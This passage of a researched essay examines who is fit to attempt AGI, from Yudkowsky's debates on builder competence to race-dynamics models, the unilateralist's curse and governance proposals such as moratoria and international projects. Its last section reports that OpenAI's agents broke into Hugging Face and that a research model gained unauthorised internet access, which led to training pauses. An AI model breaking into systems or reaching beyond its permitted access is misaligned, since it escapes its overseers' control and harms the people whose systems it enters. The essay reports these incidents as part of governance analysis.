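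The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, and at 1.3 there would be little reason to bring the date forward. The group also published in a hurry and warned that its model might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

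A Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily be AGI, because it could be excellent at running experiments and still be poor at work where nobody can quickly check the result. But it could find better algorithms, reduce running costs and help design chips and robots, which would improve the odds on all five of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's technical steps. If such a researcher proves much harder to build than the group expects, none of the five would get that help. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down, so it does not estimate the chance that companies or governments will.

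## Which people are fit to attempt it

Nobody needs a licence to try to build AGI. Surgeons and airline pilots must pass examinations because their mistakes can kill people, and if a failed AGI could do more harm than a crashed aircraft, it seems odd to ask less of its makers. But people disagree about what to require. Some want rare intelligence, and others want caution or a record of good judgement. Others think individuals hardly matter, because large organisations with a lot of computing power do the work.

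### A field with no entrance test

Yudkowsky argued for the strictest standard. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) he describes a lunch at an early AGI conference with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience and plenty of computing power. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, the man turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky thought that nobody who rejected the accepted account of how natural minds arose could know enough about thinking to build a mind. But he was most struck that people did not have to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

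He judged that most people at these conferences were somewhat better than the average researcher in mainstream AI, but well below leading figures such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. He attributed this to a selection effect. In the early days, brilliant people like McCarthy worked on AGI because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realised that he couldn't do it. By 2008 people as able as Norvig knew their limits and made their careers in mainstream AI, which left AGI mostly to people who hadn't grasped the difficulty.

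Yudkowsky worried about these people as a "mob" rather than as individuals, because a community can keep its lucky successes, share them and build on them. Natural selection produced human minds by keeping lucky successes too. He rated an average engineer at least six levels above natural selection, and later explained that an engineer could perhaps do in one year what evolution does in a million, which is six factors of ten. A crowd of engineers might therefore produce an AI much as evolution produced people, with about as little control over the result.

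This is a fair description of how language models came about. Researchers trying to improve translation contributed one part, others contributed more, and the field kept whatever worked without a theory of why it worked. But the selection effect has since reversed. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that a breakthrough might bring people of Norvig's ability back to AGI, and after 2012 many of the best computer scientists moved into the work that led to today's models. He also underrated what individuals from the old AGI community could do. Shane Legg, who argued with him online the same week, co-founded DeepMind two years later.

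### The team his institute wanted

Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, hoped to build AGI itself. Its guide for applicants, *So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer*, dates from 2005 or earlier. A seed AI is a program designed to begin recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system improves its successor. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes a passage saying that the institute's theory would save time and require fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". Yudkowsky wrote that he knew people who had understood his earlier theory on the first try and could fill gaps in an explanation from a few hints, but still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

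Readers remembered the guide as warning that the world's best programmers might not be good enough. It then added that the team would probably write in Java, a programming language common in business. One reader compared this to announcing plans for a time machine and then buying the parts at a discount store. Yudkowsky later said that anyone able to write an AI could do it in an ordinary language, because coding was not the hard part.

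Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, set out a more detailed list in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose aims would be good for people. Muehlhauser wanted what he called superhero mathematicians, with six qualities:

- mathematical ability at about the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because the team would have to invent a lot of new mathematics
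- trustworthiness, because most of the work could make AI more dangerous if it leaked
- altruism
- determination
- enough commitment to reducing AI risk to turn down offers from hedge funds or Google
- unusual rationality

He thought the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0". Some invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the mathematical ability and one in ten has each of the other five qualities, all independently. Of the 7 billion people alive in 2012, the number who qualify is

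7 × 10^9 × 10^−4 × 10^−5 = 7

Muehlhauser didn't expect to find such people, so he planned to train them. The institute would look for strong mathematicians, teach them about AI risk and rationality, keep the few who became committed, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

Readers questioned the test of ability. An Olympiad gold medallist wrote that no employer had contacted them about the medal in 20 years and that they had hardly used the skills since university. Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who worked with the institute, said most people of that ability had no medal and some medallists fell short of it. He later helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. So the institute spotted one important researcher, although his best-known work was on a kind of system it had not planned to build.

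Another reader noticed that the team seemed to have room for only one philosopher, presumably Yudkowsky, and asked who would catch his mistakes. This reader preferred people who suspect that every idea contains a flaw. The list also omitted the ability to run an organisation. The institute had an income of less than a million dollars a year and was still arranging for a professional bookkeeper. After Karnofsky (2012) reviewed the institute from outside in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints about its past competence were generally correct.

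A very high standard can also discourage capable people from applying. The institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* reports that more than one brilliant and capable person had not got in touch because they weren't sure they were good enough. When applicants have to judge themselves, a demanding description discourages those who doubt their ability but has little effect on confident people, including unqualified ones.

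### Judging people who think differently

Ben Goertzel, who led several AGI projects and helped found the conferences that Yudkowsky described, replied in the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He did not trust Yudkowsky to judge people who thought very differently from him. Goertzel argued that one can compare people's skill at proving theorems or designing experiments, but that nobody knew which skills AGI would require, and a researcher who seemed mediocre to Yudkowsky might excel at something Yudkowsky could not recognise.

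Yudkowsky replied by asking whether somebody could know enough to build a mind without relying on luck and still be a creationist. Goertzel firmly answered that somebody could, because understanding minds and explaining the origin of the universe are different subjects. Another reader mentioned Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS. Such cases show that people can do excellent science in one area and reason badly in another, but not that the same people can be trusted to judge whether an AGI is safe. Judging safety requires weighing unwelcome evidence, which is closer to what Mullis got wrong.

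Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's impressions of who was brilliant may have tended to match people's reputations only because he relied on the same cues as everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that people cannot fake mathematics in a conversation, and that he knew of no better standard. He claimed only that he could make gross distinctions correctly most of the time. He was probably right, but a method that can rule out a creationist isn't necessarily good enough to choose between two capable teams.

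The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a failed attempt can still be worthwhile. At 12, he tried to write a program that would pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but he got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. Yudkowsky used him as an example of someone who did not see why the problem was hard. Aaronson replied that he had never really expected to succeed, that he had learned something from a day's work, and that AGI researchers might achieve something even if they failed at their stated goal. Yudkowsky answered that one can also learn something by taking an alarm clock apart.

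Aaronson and Yudkowsky were using different standards because they had different failures in mind. Aaronson's program could waste only a day of his time. Most failed AI experiments are like that, and the field has learned a great deal from them. Yudkowsky was thinking of an attempt that fails after the machine has become powerful. A sensible rule would let almost anyone make the first kind of attempt and very few people make the second, but it would be hard to apply because researchers can't be sure in advance what a new system will be able to do.

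How capable the people must be also depends on how hard alignment is. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, describes the institute's argument that an AGI without a provably safe design would probably become superhuman quickly and create a future with no place for people. He agreed that the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. A careful, competent team may be enough if he is right, but if the institute is right, even an Olympiad medallist may not be.

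### People who are confident that they are safe

Another reader thought Yudkowsky was wrong to fear AI scientists who were not clever enough to make a safe AI. This reader feared Yudkowsky himself, because he believed he was clever enough. When someone objected that Yudkowsky would not run an AI without a formal proof of its safety, the reply was that he was more likely to convince himself he had such a proof than to have one.

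The same reader suggested a formula for comparing would-be builders:

fitness = intelligence × precision / self-estimated precision

He didn't define precision, but it could mean how often a person's judgements are right. Under the formula, someone who is right 60 times in 100 but expects to be right 95 times gets only 63 per cent of their intelligence score. They would keep the full score if they expected to be right 60 times. Oddly, someone who is right ten times in 100 and knows it also keeps the full score, though they would at least realise that they should not be the one to decide.

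Yudkowsky had already been through an overconfident period. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry partly because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI came first.

His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how this ended. In late 2002 he reviewed his AI proposals from 1997 and saw that, if they had done anything at all, the result would have been disastrous. He realised that he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build AGI. This was hard to say because the field gave credit to people who had code, or who said they needed only money to start writing it. He also suspected that AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but that killing everyone by mistake never seemed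 quite real to them.

Yudkowsky had prepared careful arguments for accepting the risk. He then realized that good arguments would not protect him, and that he could be killed even if his team was the best in the world, because the best might still not be good enough. He decided not to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

Legg objected to this plan in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would miss important things and take longer than whoever built the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky answered that making a system do the right thing was the same problem as designing it, so safety could not be added as a separate module. Legg has turned out to be right about who would be first, because Yudkowsky's institute has not built an AGI and DeepMind became part of one of the leading AI companies. Most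 of what researchers know about aligning language models also comes from working with real ones. None of this answers Yudkowsky's main point that a team can be first and still fail.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks Yudkowsky learned only part of the lesson. He found that Yudkowsky had written about his early neglect of alignment, but not about his habit of overrating his own insights into AI. Garfinkel notes that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also worked on a programming language called Flare, and claimed in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2008 Yudkowsky still imagined a small group with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". When Hanson pressed him, he said that world output could plausibly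 grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full survey would look better. Critics of the review replied that anyone who does original work in a new field will have a mixed record. That is a good defence of Yudkowsky as a thinker, and he saw early that AGI would matter, but it does less to support his case for exceptional builders. He was highly intelligent and deeply concerned about humanity's future, yet for several years he misjudged both the danger of his plans and his team's ability to carry them out. An outsider with the authority to reject those plans might have caught both mistakes, which an intelligence test would not have done.

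### The unilateralist's curse

Better people would not be enough if there were many separate groups. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several groups can each take an action on their own and the consequences fall on everybody. Suppose that ten groups could build a certain AGI, that it would in fact be unsafe, and that each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Then

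P(at least one proceeds) = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If ten groups decide independently whether to build the machine, and each is right 95 per cent of the time, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one builds it when it should not be built. With three groups the chance is 14 per cent, and with a hundred it is over 99. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent with ten groups, each group would have to cut its error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

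The calculation assumes independence, so that one group's mistake makes another's no more likely. AI companies are not independent in this way. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and run similar tests. Suppose instead that the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, that each group then has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, and that nobody is wrong otherwise. Each group still makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, but

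P(at least one proceeds) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 0.10

With shared evidence, the chance that any of the ten groups proceeds falls from 40 to 10 per cent. But when that evidence is misleading, about five of the groups go ahead together, and they may be reassured by each other's agreement.

The curse also affects which group acts. Suppose that the attempt would do one unit of net harm, and that each group's estimate of its value has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group would wrongly think the attempt worthwhile 16 per cent of the time, but with ten independent groups the chance that at least one does is 82 per cent. On average, the most optimistic of the ten overestimates the value by about 1.5 units, so it sees the attempt as half a unit better than doing nothing. Even if every group is competent and careful, the one that goes ahead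 is likely to be the one that has underestimated the danger most, much as Yudkowsky thought AGI conferences attracted those who had underestimated the difficulty.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group give weight to what the others have decided, even if its own estimate favours going ahead. In the first example, if a group could proceed only when at least one of the other nine agreed that the AGI was safe, the chance of a mistaken attempt would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent. But the same rule would also block a safe attempt if only one group recognised that it was safe.

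### Exceptional people and large teams

A volunteer once told Yudkowsky that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough to help, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anyone who was. The economist James Miller agreed with the volunteer. He argued that most useful innovation comes from gradual improvement, and that fifty people who can just about earn such a degree are worth far more for this than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. He guessed that AGI would come from many small improvements to services like Google's search engine. Carl Shulman pointed out that although four geniuses with 200 capable assistants may well achieve more than six geniuses, it doesn't follow that 2,000 capable programmers would achieve more than the four geniuses and their assistants.

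Miller proposed salaries as a test, and asked whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times as much as its average engineer. Companies now pay some AI researchers a far higher multiple. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, hundreds of times what a typical software engineer earns in a year. The bonuses suggest that companies think a few people make an enormous difference, but they may also reflect the value of knowing how a rival trains its models. They aren't evidence of whose judgement to trust on safety.

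Yudkowsky expected small groups to win. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he said that building a mind did not seem to be a matter of throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at the problem, and that it needed good people with the freedom to do long-term research. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013) quotes this and argues that people habitually give individuals too much credit. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, yet many think of Einstein as its inventor. The essay also notes that scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes and that single-author papers have nearly disappeared from science.

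Muehlhauser sided with the essay in his comments. He suspected that the easiest way to AGI was to combine many people with a lot of computing power until a clumsy system happened to start improving itself. He thought Google and China were among those who might succeed this way with the computers available 35 years later, but that the result was very unlikely to be safe. He hoped a few excellent mathematician-philosophers could reach a safe design first. Thirteen years later, his description of the method looks more accurate than Yudkowsky's, although progress has been much faster than he expected.

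Author lists roughly show how the work has grown. Three people wrote the 2012 paper on the image-recognition network, and eight wrote the 2017 transformer paper. OpenAI's first GPT paper had four authors, and its GPT-3 paper had 31. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models listed more than 3,000. These lists include people who played small parts, so they exaggerate the growth somewhat. The key ideas still tended to come from small groups, but turning them into the systems of 2026 took thousands of people to prepare data, keep huge numbers of chips running, design tasks for reinforcement learning and test the results.

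John Carmack, who programmed the games *Doom* and *Quake*, has bet against this trend. In 2022 he raised $20 million for a small company, Keen Technologies, and said that the code for AGI would probably be only tens of thousands of lines long. One person could write that much, whereas a web browser takes millions of lines. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument in 2008, according to Garfinkel, when he pointed out that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits per letter:

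3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Carmack may well be right that the code could be short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published a program of about 600 lines that trains a small GPT model. But what a language model can do depends mostly on its trained parameters, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Likewise, a genome doesn't contain what a child learns. A short program can therefore still need an enormous amount of data, computing power and labour before it does anything remarkable. In 2025 Carmack showed a robot learning to play old Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. This is a useful way to study how machines learn in real time, but the robot can do far less than the largest companies' models. He could still succeed if a new method turns out to need much less training.

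### When AI does the research

AI agents may make small teams competitive again. One mathematician, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, guided Claude to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, though training the model took a large company. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

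Doubling the success rate can more than double the benefit, because people have to check the failures too. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and spends half an hour checking each result. At March's rate, the agents do 6.9 hours of useful work and the checking takes 5 hours, a gain of 1.9 hours. At October's rate, they do 13.8 hours of useful work for the same checking, a gain of 8.8 hours. Real gains may be smaller, since some tasks matter little and some mistakes take far longer than half an hour to find.

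This help is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but an independent group would not. AI can increasingly replace the 200 assistants in Shulman's example, but only for people who can afford it. A small team also needs the computing power to train a leading model.

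The agents' weaknesses suggest what people will still have to do. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, and models still struggle to design evaluations that METR finds useful. Mathematical ability, by contrast, came first on Muehlhauser's 2012 list, and he thought it was the quality training could do least to provide. A company can now buy it from a model by the hour, but still needs people to decide which results to trust and when to stop. As agents do more of the work, fewer employees will be in a position to notice and object to a bad decision.

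## Companies, governments, everyone or no one

Training a leading model takes thousands of people and enormous numbers of chips, so institutions, more than individuals, decide who attempts AGI. Some people would leave it to the most careful companies, some to governments acting together, and some would spread the ability to build it as widely as possible. Others want nobody to attempt it for now. These views rest on different beliefs about how hard AGI is to build, and especially about whether a few institutions could stop everyone else from building it.

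### Careful companies

Dario Amodei left OpenAI over safety concerns and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and said it almost emerges from enough data and computation. He therefore thinks that nobody can stop the technology, and that if every company in the democratic countries gave up, authoritarian countries would carry on.

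On this view, a careful company cannot prevent AGI, but it can change how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that rivals can copy them, and competes for staff partly on its reputation for responsibility. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He reports that once a few recruits do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

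The main objection to the strategy, as Amodei admits, is that it works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told his staff to hurry, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, before Anthropic had released anything to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that it could promote those practices from second place.

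OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a way out of such a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise makes sense if AGI is hard enough that one project will be clearly ahead and the others will have time to notice and join it.

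It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of it in the principles that OpenAI published in April. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's agreements with two state attorneys general oblige it to adopt the charter. The campaign has asked OpenAI whether it remains committed to the promise and how it would carry it out. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself that a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough. The most likely candidate is Anthropic, but one person quoted by HotNews.ro describes relations between the two companies' leaders as total war.

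### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects caution. There are n teams. Chance gives each one a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and the team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's caution matters.

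Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ represents how much skill matters compared with haste. A team that abandons every precaution adds one point to its score. That point equals the whole gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams when μ is 1, but only a tenth of the gap when μ is 10.

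If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same s. A team that then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team ε × se/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an average cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

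s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With e and μ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less reason to make its own AI safe, but it gains just as much from cutting corners.

The calculation changes when every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the team in second place. To catch up with a leader at safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). These are equal when

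s = Δ / e

This is the most careful the leader can be and still win. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader has to accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the case where each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
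|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

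Knowledge of capabilities is harmful too. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own, and at this level of enmity they take the most when they know everyone's. Reducing enmity helps in every case. With two teams and μ at 1, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero if nobody knows any capabilities, and from 67 to 42 per cent if everyone knows all of them.

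The effect of μ connects the race to the older argument about what makes AGI hard. If AGI requires an insight that only a few brilliant people could have, skill matters most, and a team gains little by skipping safety tests. If it mainly requires computing power that several companies can buy, the leaders will be close together, and saving a few weeks on testing could decide who wins. The belief that scale is enough therefore implies a more dangerous race than Yudkowsky's old belief in rare insight, although he has always been more worried than those who believe in scale.

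These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single round, treats every precaution as a delay, and lets nobody make rules. Real companies can also gain customers by being safe. But the right-hand column resembles the AI industry, in which companies publish their test scores and hire one another's staff. Knowledge about precautions differs from knowledge about capability, because teams that can check each other's safety can agree to keep it high. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with mergers and joint projects, as ways to escape the race.

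### Governments together

The most complete merger would combine all AGI projects into one. People often compare this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, arguing that university groups were too small and companies too focused on products to solve the problems that mattered. His proposal suits someone who thinks AGI requires new ideas that long-term public research could supply. But CERN doesn't stop anyone else from doing physics, so a similar laboratory for AI would add another competing project without replacing the existing ones.

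Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and safeguards to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The project would follow the model of Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes in Intelsat depended on how much they had invested, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. A powerful country is more likely to join a project that allocates votes this way than one that gives every member an equal vote.

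In the race model, a single team has no rivals to outrun, so it can take every precaution. It could still fail because nobody understood the system well enough to control it, and no independent competitor could point out its mistakes. Whoever controlled the project might also gain power that nobody else could check. The monopoly would last only as long as AGI needed huge data centres that inspectors can find. A method that needed much less computing power would let others build it in secret.

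Some people would prefer a national project. In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. A country that races therefore has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. The paper argues that racing has severe problems even for a government that cares only about its own interests. In terms of the race model, a national project may reduce the number of teams at home, but it is likely to increase enmity abroad.

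### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving the work to one or more companies that encourage investment from many countries, including from foreign governments. These companies would have stronger internal governance, protection against governments seizing them, and a government framework for responsible development, with international agreements added where feasible. In an introduction to the paper, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or something the status quo partly resembles. He offers it without great conviction, as an option to compare with others.

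The main attraction of open global investment is that it relies on property rights, which courts already know how to enforce. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* lists this robustness among Bostrom's arguments for it. It could also lower enmity, because a country with a large stake in the winning company has less to lose if its own company comes second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a similar idea to the race model by letting companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. In the model, companies benefit from making this promise in a wide range of circumstances, and make it more often when the race is more dangerous.

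The model depends on the assumptions that AGI will be within reach of ordinary corporations and that a government can regulate them well enough. Ownership also gives little protection to people who can't afford shares. Anthropic is now a public company worth about a trillion dollars. Divided equally among everyone alive, that would be about $120 each, but most people will never own any of it. Shareholders receive part of the profit but have very little say over whether to train the next model, and they may even push the company to move faster.

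### Letting everyone build it

According to Desmarais, Altman described AGI in April 2026 as a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was for no one to have the ring. OpenAI's new principles contrast a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which control is decentralised among people. But OpenAI mostly runs its strongest models on its own computers, so it can change the terms of use or cut off people's access.

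Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, study it, retrain it and keep it for ever. Programmer Willison (2026) describes an open letter in July that defended such models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days later it published its own position. In it, Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and demanded a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on a rival's answers. He also said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models.

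Supporters of openness think that people can survive the failures and that defenders will gain at least as much as attackers from having the technology. They also doubt that any company or government deserves to control AGI alone. Opponents mainly object that nobody can recall an open model after its release, whereas the owner of a closed model can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. Users can also train away an open model's safeguards.

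The danger depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because that lag is all the time the public has to prepare after a closed model shows a dangerous ability.

A short gap makes it harder for a few careful companies to control the outcome, but it doesn't mean that everyone can build AGI. Downloading a model is far easier than training one, and projects that combine computers in many places have worked on a much smaller scale than the leading companies. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

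6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

or about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 four years earlier.

Openness also affects the race among the leaders. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, concluded that its short-term effects were mostly good. But he warned that sharing code and scientific results could make the race so close when advanced AI arrived that any team slowed down by its safety method would lose. He thought it much safer to be open about safety measures and goals. This agrees with the race model, where a small lead leaves little room for caution.

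### No one, for now

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AGI has become much easier to build than to control, want everyone to stop trying to build it. In their 2025 book they propose an international treaty that would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. The limit is so low because they expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful methods for the same reason.

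The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. A person could sign it because nobody has shown the project to be safe, without believing that disaster is certain.

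A ban on superintelligence might still allow AGI, depending on how the law defines superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban that would also cover AGI, because it applies to systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", according to their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

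The usual objection is the one that Amodei makes: a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. A small example shows when this is true. Two countries each value a safe victory at 1, the other's safe victory at 0.2, a disaster at 0, and a world in which neither builds AGI at 0.6. Any AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing disaster, and if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. One country's expected results are:

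| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If both countries hold back, neither has a reason to break the agreement, but if either expects the other to race, it will race too. If the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.8, more than the 0.6 from holding back, so both countries will be tempted to cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' situation.

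So governments that think AGI is very dangerous can keep a ban out of self-interest, but those that think it fairly safe need someone to enforce one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. Both outcomes are possible in the example. Even with a 90 per cent chance of disaster, a country that expects the other to race gets 0.06 from racing and 0.02 from holding back, because it would suffer the disaster either way. It would hold back only if joining the race made disaster much more likely.

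Trust therefore matters more than a shared fear of disaster, and it depends on what each side can verify. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a signatory of the Statement proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Satellites can see data centres, and the author expects rapid AI self-improvement to need a lot of new capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. The author hoped for a deal during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Amodei reports that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might build some trust but would not limit what either country builds.

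### What the builders said and did in 2026

Until this summer, most leaders of AI companies treated a slowdown as a matter for the distant future. They changed their minds after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever also signed. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the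 frontier" of automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its training while it wrote new safeguards, because GPT-6 Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI defines as critical. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, and on 3 September it released Astra. Its safeguards for the model included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra monitoring, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

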